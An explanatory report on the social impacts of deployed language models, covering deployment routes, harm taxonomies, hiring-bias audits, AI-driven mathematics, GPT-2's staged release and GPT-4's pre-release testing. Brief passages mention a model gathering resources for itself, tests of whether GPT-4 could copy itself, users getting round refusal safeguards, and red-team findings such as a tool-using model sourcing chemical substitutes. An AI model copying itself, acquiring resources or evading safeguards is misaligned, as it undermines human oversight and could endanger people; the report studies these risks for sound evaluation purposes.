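# Social impacts of deployed language models: what developers are expected to prepare for and what they advise society to do

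## Language models and what counts as a social impact

The social impacts of language models are the changes their use causes in how people live, work and are governed. These include both losses and gains, such as quicker customer service or help with code. Many affect people who never chose to use a language model, such as a call-centre worker whose employer buys one. The companies that build the models, including the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic, study these effects and publish advice on how governments and institutions should prepare for them.

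### What a language model is

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another, to make the word that actually followed a little more probable. (In practice the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and style that no programmer wrote down. To produce text, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats.

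The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most organisations that want a language model therefore use one that somebody else has trained.

One language model can serve many purposes. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, gave an early explanation of why. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to do one thing, predict the next word. Such varied pages include examples of many tasks, such as a question followed by its answer or a phrase beside its translation, so a program has to learn something of each task to predict them well. GPT-2 could therefore answer questions, summarise and translate without training specific to those tasks, though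 much less well than systems built for them. It scored 70.7 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7 per cent, and people score above 92. GPT-2 also made basic errors about the physical world, sometimes describing fires burning under water.

After this first stage, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this second stage hardly affected GPT-4's exam results, and the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after it. The second stage did change the model's behaviour, including how closely it kept to the facts and to the conduct OpenAI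 wanted.

Newer models also work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers connect them to tools such as a web browser, turning them into agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

### How models reach people

Deployment means making a model available for real use, usually as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues explain, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. These may include filters that block harmful requests or answers.

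A chat product of this kind is the most visible route. A second is paid access for other firms, which send text to the developer's computers, receive the model's answer, and build their own products around the exchange. OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) reports that more than a million organisations paid for business use, either through a workplace version of ChatGPT or through this kind of direct access.

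The third route is to publish the weights as files that anyone can download and run. This gives researchers and poorer organisations a model they could not have trained themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that it also means the developer cannot recall the model, others can remove its safeguards more easily, and it may run where nobody monitors it.

People can also end up using a model without looking for one. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the examples of Google Search, which now has an AI mode, and Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

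OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September 2026. The figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. These figures leave out people who use only competitors' models, and they count a person who asks one question a week the same as a person who works with ChatGPT all day. Use also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2025, found that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

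### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer puts the model to use in a product, service or workplace, and the user types the question or sets the task. One firm can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but the roles are often separate.

Some banks, including Commonwealth Bank and Morgan Stanley, are customers of the developer OpenAI. If a bank uses a developer's model for a customer-service assistant on its website, the developer chose the training text, decided what the model should refuse, and sets the terms on which the bank may use it. The developer can also update or withdraw the model.

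The bank decides what the assistant is for, which documents it can search, whether it can block a lost card or only answer questions, and when a human takes over. The bank also decides whether to keep the telephone line open for people who would rather not use the assistant. Customers control only what they ask and whether they believe the answer.

Suppose a bank's assistant misstates an overdraft fee. The model may have made the figure up, the bank may have loaded last year's price list, or the customer may have asked about the wrong account. These errors look the same from outside. Knowledge, like control, is divided between the developer and the bank. The developer knows how the model performed in tests but cannot directly see how many call-centre jobs the bank has left unfilled since deploying the model. The bank knows that, but knows far less about why the model behaves as it does. If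 the bank had downloaded the weights and run them on its own machines, the developer would see even less and could no longer correct the bank's copy of the model.

Some of the people most affected hold none of these roles. A call-centre employee can lose shifts to the assistant without having built, bought or used it.

### Capability, risk, harm and impact

A capability is something a model can do. In 2023 GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth. This large jump in capability did not by itself change anything for lawyers or their clients. A social impact would follow only if law firms adopted the model, trusted it with certain work, and then changed their hiring, fees or advice. Whether that happens depends on people and rules outside the model.

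Developers can measure capabilities before release and sometimes forecast them before training ends. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and the forecast was close for most of the problems it tried. Effects on society are much harder to predict from such tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

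A harm is a loss that somebody has suffered, and a risk is a harm that might happen, with some likelihood and severity. A bank's assistant can write fluent, confident answers about mortgages, which is a capability. It might give a customer the wrong repayment date, and that risk exists from the day the assistant is deployed, even if the mistake never occurs. If a customer misses a payment because of the wrong date and has to pay a penalty, that is a harm.

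It would be a social impact if people across a country came to make financial decisions based on a chatbot's advice, or if banks closed branches because assistants handled most enquiries. One penalty hardly counts. The same impact can be both a benefit and a harm. For example, the shift from branches to assistants might suit a customer who lives fifty miles from the nearest branch but badly hurt one who cannot use a computer.

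A few well-documented cases are enough to show that a harm occurs, but to show an impact, researchers need to know how widespread a change is and what would have happened without the model. For example, Bengio and colleagues regard the harms from AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but find that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

### Misuse, malfunction and ordinary use

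Language models can cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to harm others, as when a fraudster has a model write emails that appear to come from a bank. A malfunction is a system failure that causes harm nobody intended. For example, the bank's own assistant might promise a customer a refund that does not exist.

A structural effect results from many ordinary uses together, rather than from any single faulty or malicious use. For example, if the bank's assistant works as intended and other banks and shops install similar ones, together they could hire far fewer school-leavers to answer enquiries, even if every conversation is accurate and polite. There is weak early evidence of a similar effect on work. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations, including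 writing. They classify such effects as "systemic risks", but the European Union's AI Act uses that phrase for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. "Structural effect" avoids this confusion and can also include benefits.

Who can address a harm depends largely on its cause. A developer can limit misuse by training the model to refuse and by closing offenders' accounts, and the police can pursue the offenders. If the model malfunctions, the developer can make it more reliable and the bank can check the answers customers receive. With a structural effect, there is no faulty answer to correct or offender to ban. The developer could withdraw the model, but the bank's customers would lose a service that works, and the bank could probably buy a similar model elsewhere. Most of the remedies for structural effects are in the hands of employers, schools and legislators.

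These categories overlap. An invented refund does more damage when ordinary use has led customers to stop checking what the assistant tells them. Overreliance, or trusting a model more than its reliability warrants, therefore involves both malfunction and structural effects.

Developers' early forecasts focused on misuse. In 2019 OpenAI expected models like GPT-2 to bring writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and improved speech recognition. The harms it expected were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. Neither list included effects on employment or schooling. By 2023 the GPT-4 report listed over-reliance among the foreseen risks, alongside disinformation and cybersecurity, and OpenAI promised in a footnote to share further thoughts on "the social and economic implications of AI systems".

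### Preparing a model and preparing a society

Preparing for AI can mean two different jobs. One is the developer's job of preparing a particular model for release. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had outside specialists try to provoke harmful answers, adjusted the model, and wrote a system card, a document published with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer can choose whether to do this work.

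The other job is to prepare institutions for the use of such models, whoever made them. An exam board may have to change how it tests students, and a legislature may have to decide what support people get when they lose work. Bengio and colleagues discuss part of this as societal resilience, the ability of institutions and people to withstand, repair and adapt to harm from AI. Their examples include stronger critical infrastructure and tools that detect AI-generated content. They argue for it because developers' safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

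Developers have combined decisions about their own products with advice to society since at least GPT-2. OpenAI at first withheld the full model and published a much smaller one, beginning what it later called staged release. In the same announcement, it argued that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misuse, and asked governments to monitor the "societal impact and diffusion" of AI more systematically. Three months later, it was sharing larger versions with outside partners working on "societal preparedness".

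The two jobs are connected because a developer that withholds a model gives others time to prepare. The developer cannot make them use that time, and it may be short if others can build the same model. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results.

Governments also have to decide when to act, usually before the effects are clear. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

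## How benefits and harms are classified

Since 2019, developers and researchers have published several schemes for classifying the effects of language models. The schemes use different criteria, such as who is using the model, how a harm comes about, or how large a change is. The choice of criteria matters because testers and planners easily overlook effects that lack their own category.

### Five schemes, 2019 to 2026

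*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and sorted the model's effects by use. It began with a table of beneficial uses in software engineering, writing, art, entertainment and health, then covered misuse, the detection of machine-written text, and bias under separate headings. It divided potential misusers by skill and resources, from curious or ideologically driven amateurs, to programmers able to build a spam tool, to well-funded groups such as those sponsored by states. This classification suited OpenAI's need to decide whether releasing larger versions of GPT-2 would do more good through ordinary use than harm through misuse.

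Two years later Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, divided the field by mechanism, meaning the way a harm comes about. The authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas:

- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity: the model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in the text it learned from.
- Information hazards: the model reveals private or dangerous information, or correctly infers it.
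- Misinformation harms: the model gives a high probability to false or misleading statements.
- Malicious uses: people set out to do harm with the model.
- Human-computer interaction harms: the experience of conversation leads people to trust the model too much or disclose too much to it.
- Automation, access and environmental harms: widely used applications benefit some groups more than others, make some jobs worse and have environmental costs.

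Knowing the mechanism behind a harm helps developers see where to look for a remedy. If a model can reveal someone's address because the address was in its training text, the developer can remove such details before training. Weidinger and colleagues cautioned that a harm is not always easiest to stop at its origin. They also marked each risk as observed or anticipated. In 2021, they classed discrimination as observed and damage to the livelihoods of artists and writers as anticipated.

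OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 has twelve headings: hallucinations (invented statements); harmful content; harms of representation, allocation and quality of service; disinformation; weapons; privacy; cybersecurity; risky emergent behaviour, such as a model gathering resources for itself; interactions with other systems; economic impacts; acceleration (a race between developers that could lower safety standards); and overreliance. These were the areas that OpenAI and its outside specialists explored before release, so the list mixes faults in the model's answers with things people might do with it and changes in the wider economy. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories overlap and did not present them as an ideal taxonomy.

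OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) sorts effects into harms, benefits and a third group based on size, "large-scale transformations". The harms include disinformation, environmental damage, emotional attachment and loss of control. The benefits include uses in healthcare, climate and energy. The transformations include economic impacts and the acceleration of science. OpenAI did not label the transformations good or bad, which makes sense for changes that help some people and hurt others. It also did not say how large a change has to be to belong in this group.

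Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under systemic risks, they discuss labour markets and human autonomy. The 2025 edition of their report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves these broader concerns to other assessments, such as that of a United Nations scientific panel, to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

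The three OpenAI schemes are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI wrote each for a particular model and has since released newer ones. The 2026 scheme used by Bengio and colleagues is the most current of the five, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report that contains it. Weidinger and colleagues finished their survey in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and described it as a snapshot. It is still useful for unequal treatment, which it covers in much more detail than the 2026 scheme.

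### One hiring assistant under each scheme

Suppose thousands of firms use the same assistant to screen job applicants. It reads each CV, recommends whether to interview the applicant, suggests a salary and writes a short note for the recruiter. Some firms also have it conduct first interviews by phone.

Screening software already operates on this scale. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), virtually all Fortune 500 companies use software from one supplier, Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

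| Scheme | Effects of the assistant that fit | Effects with no clear place |
|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues, 2019 | Stereotypes in its notes; detection of applications that another model wrote | Hiring as a beneficial use; changes to recruiters' jobs |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Unfair rejection; leaks of private facts; false statements about applicants; worse jobs for recruiters | All benefits; the same error repeated across firms |
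| OpenAI's GPT-4 card, 2023 | Unfair rejection; invented facts; overreliance by recruiters; similar decisions across firms | Benefits, apart from a brief mention of better matching of candidates to jobs |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o card, 2024 | Stereotypes; guesses about applicants from their voices; changes in the economy | Unfair rejection on the basis of a written CV |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Invented facts; recruiters who accept scores without checking; changes in demand for workers | Bias and privacy |

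The GPT-4 system card has the clearest category for the effects of many firms using the same assistant. OpenAI described, under "interactions with other systems", the risk that independent decision-makers consult the same model and so make similar decisions. Its example was several banks asking GPT-4 about threats to the economy. The same reasoning applies to hiring. An applicant whose unusual career puts off one recruiter can try another firm, but if thousands of firms use an assistant that marks down unusual careers, every application may fail for the same reason. Each firm will see only its own rejection, not the wider pattern.

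Bengio and colleagues left out bias because it was outside their report's scope, and did not suggest that it no longer mattered. But someone who used their three categories as a complete checklist could check whether the assistant invents qualifications and whether it replaces recruiters, and never check whether it treats men and women alike.

### Three kinds of unequal treatment

Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, such as interviews, salaries or loans. Representational harm is the stereotyping, misrepresentation or demeaning of a group. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. The hiring assistant could cause all three. It might suggest a lower salary for a woman than for an equally qualified man, describe her as "supportive" and him as "decisive", and misunderstand applicants with certain accents by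 phone.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested for allocative and representational harm in the same experiment. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, presenting the applicant as a man and as a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the applicant's career record and qualifications the same but changed the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about memberships and languages, and some descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models then read every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert. Each time, the models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short rationale.

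The average salary estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or roughly $500 to $1,400 a year on a $50,000 salary. This is evidence of allocative bias that is small for each applicant but consistent. The rationales also used more words for warmth and fewer for agency (drive and independence) for women. This is a representational difference, although it largely followed the descriptive wording that the researchers had inserted.

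Keita and colleagues ran a further test on 300 CVs with four of the models to separate the effects of wording and name. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Male-coded wording raised it in all four models in both roles. If men and women describe themselves differently, hiding applicants' names would therefore remove only part of the gap.

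Gao and colleagues reached a different result with a simpler decision, a yes or no to a telephone screening. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, approved applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.37 to 3.01 points.

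The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. One of the newest, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. This explanation fits the sequence of results, but they did not test it directly.

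The two studies are compatible, because a model can be slightly more likely to recommend a woman for interview and still suggest a lower salary for her. An audit of one decision therefore cannot show that an assistant is unbiased in another. Both studies were simulations, and in real hiring a firm's instructions to the assistant and the recruiter who reads its recommendations could shrink or widen the gaps. Keita and colleagues tested some models as old as GPT-3.5, so their salary figures may not hold for the newest systems.

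Employers can also introduce bias through the wording of their job advertisements. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of six open-weight models. When an advertisement used assertive, "agentic" language, models acting as recruiters gave women lower scores. Language that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates and led models playing non-White job-seekers to express less interest in applying. The effects came mainly from an explicit label for the candidate's demographic group, which real applications often lack, so they may be smaller in practice. Because the employer writes the advertisement, the developer cannot correct its wording in advance.

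OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o offer some evidence about quality of service. OpenAI compared the model's performance on its own standard voices with its performance on 27 English voices from speakers in a wide range of countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did slightly, but not significantly, worse with the varied voices. The tests used computer-generated speech based on those voices and did not cover background noise or people talking over one another, so the results are reassuring about accents in clear English but much less so about an applicant calling from a noisy bus.

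OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to judge traits such as intelligence from a person's voice, something an employer might well ask for. In tests of this and related requests, such as naming a speaker's accent, the model responded as intended 84 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent for an early version.

### Why benefits are less well classified

Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out benefits. They wrote that a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh benefits against risks, which would require a separate study of the benefits. The GPT-4 card also concentrated on safety problems. OpenAI said it wanted to encourage more work on them and was not suggesting that they necessarily outweighed the benefits.

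When developers do cover benefits, they mostly list examples. Solaiman and colleagues listed uses of GPT-2 by field, such as code completion in software engineering and chatbots in entertainment. Their table shows how people used the model, but not whether programmers finished sooner or wrote better software. The GPT-4o system card reports that the model answered 89.4 per cent of a set of medical licensing questions correctly, against 78.2 per cent for its predecessor. These scores measure capability, and OpenAI acknowledged that such tests do not measure usefulness in real clinical work.

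Schemes classify harms in more detail than benefits partly because a list of harms helps a developer decide what to test and who should fix each problem. Benefits seem to need less classification because a firm that gains from a model will pay for it, though this leaves out benefits to people other than the customer, such as an applicant who hears back in a day rather than a month.

Benefits can also be harder to see than harms. A rejected applicant may suspect discrimination and sue, as in the Workday case. If the assistant recommends an applicant whom a human recruiter would have overlooked, that applicant will probably never know that the assistant made a difference.

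The terms for unequal treatment could also describe benefits. If the assistant gave overlooked applicants a fairer share of interviews, that would be an allocative benefit. Weidinger and colleagues mention that language technology may help people who cannot read or who have learning disabilities, which would be a quality-of-service benefit. Classifying benefits by who gains would be more useful to a government than listing them by industry, because the government could compare the result with a list of who loses.

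### Is faster science a large-scale transformation?

Scientific acceleration is a good test of OpenAI's third category. The GPT-4o card distinguishes mundane acceleration, in which scientists do routine tasks faster, from transformative acceleration, in which AI removes bottlenecks in work such as devising new theories. The evidence in 2024 was modest. One outside tester thought GPT-4o's understanding of quantum physics would make it a more intelligent brainstorming partner.

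By the end of 2026, mathematics provided much stronger evidence. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the leading news had still been that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

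The cost also suggests a change in how mathematics is done. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. It estimates the average computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for around one in eleven. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

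Counts of solved problems can mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier and the site recorded the solutions late. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* adds that mathematical results differ in significance, so a hundred minor ones may matter less than one major one. The results of 2026 partly meet this objection, since they include the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI's October results cover 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important, although AI systems judged what belonged on that list. Even when a problem is important to mathematicians, its solution may not be useful to anyone else.

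"Large-scale transformation" seems a fair description for mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October results, Tim Santens wrote that the discipline "will have to undergo a massive transformation". OpenAI's results do not establish a transformation of science as a whole, still less of daily life. Mathematicians need no laboratory and can check many of their proofs by computer, while chemists still have to run experiments and drug companies still have to test medicines on patients. Most people will benefit from a new theorem only if somebody finds a use for it, which may take decades or never happen.

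### Benefit and harm at once

The same results can advance mathematics and make life worse for some mathematicians. *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026) compares using AI in research to doping. Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, describes colleagues who first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or proofread a calculation, and later asked it which calculation to perform. In the GPT-4o card's terms, this is a move from mundane towards transformative acceleration. Gallagher had what the essay calls "the ideal job" and valued the shared work of discovery. The essay also puts some of the blame on mathematicians' older habits of chasing prizes and publications.

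djbinder compares mathematicians with professional players of the board game Go, who can go on competing with one another however strong the machines become. A mathematical problem needs proving only once. Everyone who wants to build on the theorem gains when the proof arrives early, but a researcher who has spent ten years on the problem loses the chance to solve it. Other mathematicians may see their earlier work become more useful. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, found a technique of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions "deeply creative".

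Weidinger and colleagues foresaw a similar conflict in the arts. A model might produce stories or songs close enough to an author's work to replace it without infringing copyright. The author would lose income, but more people could get cheap educational or creative material.

When two applicants compete for one interview, a hiring assistant's preference for either puts the other at a disadvantage, which is why Gao and colleagues object to the newer models' bias as well as the older one. Other effects of the same assistant, such as a quicker reply, can help both applicants, including the one who does not get the interview.

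A safeguard can help one group and harm another. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which methods for reducing abusive language also biased models against marginalised groups. A developer that measured only the amount of abusive language would have recorded an improvement and missed the bias.

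## Foreseeing social impacts before release

Developers have tried several ways to anticipate a model's effects before releasing it to everyone. For GPT-2, OpenAI released weaker versions first, watched for misuse, and had researchers test whether readers believed the model's stories and whether software could recognise them. For GPT-4, it asked outside experts to look for dangerous uses and asked forecasters how the launch would affect other developers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of their strongest models to selected organisations before releasing them to the public.

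### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 in 2019, starting with the smallest. The version with 124 million parameters (weights) came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, which made them more useful but also better suited to producing fake news and spam. OpenAI hoped the nine-month delay would give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become warier of what it read.

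In May, OpenAI published hundreds of thousands of text samples from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, to help with the countermeasures. Anyone could use the samples to train a detector, even for the versions they could not yet run.

OpenAI also worked with four outside partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's text after the model was trained further on a specialised subject. The standard terms for sharing the model, published by Solaiman and colleagues, barred partners from using it commercially or passing it on. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any paper 30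 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could veto the publication of this research into its own model, but only on safety grounds.

### Looking for signs of misuse

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It was looking for the three tiers of misuser described earlier, from amateurs to state-sponsored groups.

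Amateurs can do damage. In 2016, Twitter users fed offensive phrases to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Tay began posting offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. GPT-2 did not learn from its conversations, but users could still give it malicious prompts. Programmers in the middle tier had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, where some malicious groups organise. OpenAI thought turning such connections into a working tool for abuse would take time, and judged the immediate risk minimal.

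While monitoring for misuse, OpenAI found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), but it found no direct misuse on public forums and only a few explicit plans. Most people who discussed misuse understood little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed their interest, which had faded by mid-May, to press coverage of the original announcement. The announcement's warning about misuse may therefore have prompted some of the discussion.

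These findings are reassuring about amateurs and, to a lesser extent, programmers, but they provide very little evidence about states, which have no reason to discuss their plans on a public forum. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and admitted that it could not devote significant resources to countering the most advanced groups.

The Middlebury researchers directly tested what an extremist could do with GPT-2. They further trained four copies of the model, one each on white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist texts and Marxist-Leninist texts. They then had each copy write about 50 passages beginning "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, with occasional lapses. For example, the white-supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several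 lines, probably because one manifesto sets out its opponents' arguments to rebut them. The experiment showed that a small group could produce propaganda this way, but the researchers did not test whether it would persuade anyone.

### Whether readers believed GPT-2

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, each of the three largest versions of the model wrote 20 continuations of a real *New York Times* article, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers considered stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two largest versions about 75 per cent of the time. The latter rate was statistically similar to that for real *Times* articles.

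A propagandist with an editor might choose the best stories by hand, but someone flooding the internet with automated text would be unlikely to, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. Each version of the model generated 300 stories from the opening sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

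The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger versions was not statistically significant, although the largest version's best stories scored higher. This suggested that releasing the largest version would add little to the danger of fake news once the 774-million version was public. It was one of the findings that gave OpenAI the confidence to release the largest version.

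Many readers who noticed inaccuracies explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. But one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that the author might be a machine. Solaiman and colleagues took this as a reason to educate the public about language models.

The second study covered a single news event, and its readers were better educated and more Democratic than Americans in general. Kreps and McCain also measured only whether people found a story credible. They did not test whether it changed people's opinions or votes, which is what worries people most about disinformation.

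### Detecting machine-written text

OpenAI's best detector could tell text by the largest GPT-2 model from human writing with about 95 per cent accuracy. OpenAI built it from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and trained it on examples of both GPT-2 and human text. The detector was less accurate on short texts, passing 90 per cent only at about 70 words. Training GPT-2 further could also make its text harder to detect. The accuracy of a simpler detection method fell from about 84 to 76 per cent after OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

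A detector that is 95 per cent accurate is less useful than it sounds when machine-written text is rare. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 comments, 100 of them machine-written, and its detector misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 95 machine-written comments and 495 human-written ones.

- Of the 100 machine-written comments, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 human comments, it wrongly flags 5 per cent, or 495.
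- It therefore flags 590 comments in all, and 495 of them, or 84 per cent, are human.

OpenAI tested its detector on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written texts. With that mix and the same error rate, only 5 per cent of flagged texts would be human-written. The newspaper would need a detector that wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of human comments for even half of the flags to be correct.

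A detector that almost never mislabels human writing can be useful even if it misses most machine-written text. The Middlebury researchers tried GROVER, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI, on their extremist passages. It missed most of the machine-written ones but labelled nearly all the human writing correctly. If such a detector flags even 1 or 2 per cent of an account's posts, investigators have good reason to look more closely. An account with 1,000 machine-written posts would get 10 or 20 flags, while one with 1,000 human-written posts would get almost none. This works for an account with many posts, but it would not help a teacher judge a single essay.

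Solaiman and colleagues expected machine-generated writing to become harder to detect from the text alone as models improved. They advised websites to also use other signs, such as how long a user took to write a message and how many accounts shared an internet address. They added that these signs might help detect the use of language models in education. This is one of the few references to schools in OpenAI's work on GPT-2.

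### Expert testing and forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after six months of safety research, risk assessment and adjustment. It recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare for red teaming, which means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. OpenAI began with its best guess about where the risks were highest, had the experts test those areas, adjusted the model and tested again.

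The weapons experts compared GPT-4 with search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy, though its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. The experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. The cybersecurity experts found that it could draft convincing phishing emails and explain some flaws in short pieces of code, but was poor at writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws.

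Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemistry papers, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. With these tools, the model found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was a safe example, but the same method could have found substitutes for a dangerous chemical. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but when the tester ordered one of the compounds, it arrived at their home. Testing GPT-4 alone would not have revealed this risk.

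OpenAI used the findings to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests more often. It reported that the finished model was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, although determined users could still get round the safeguards.

Expert testing can miss risks. Most of OpenAI's testers were highly educated and had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers probably skewed the testing towards risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Testers also may not get the version that is released. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested earlier versions of GPT-4 and found that they could not copy themselves to new computers and gather resources on their own. The released model was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

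Before a model is released, a chemist can find out whether it gives useful advice about poisons, but not how many people will ask for that advice. An education specialist can show that it writes good essays without knowing whether schools will ban it, ignore it or change their exams.

OpenAI used forecasters to assess one social risk of launching GPT-4, that it would intensify the race between developers and so lower safety standards. It chose people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the launch date, publicity and commercial terms would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months, and launching more quietly than OpenAI had launched GPT-3, would slow the race. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting the extra six months.

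OpenAI called this kind of forecasting experimental. Nobody can check the forecasters' main conclusion, because it depends on how other developers would have behaved after a later launch. Unlike a list of risks, though, the exercise gave OpenAI a specific alternative to consider.

### The restricted releases of 2026

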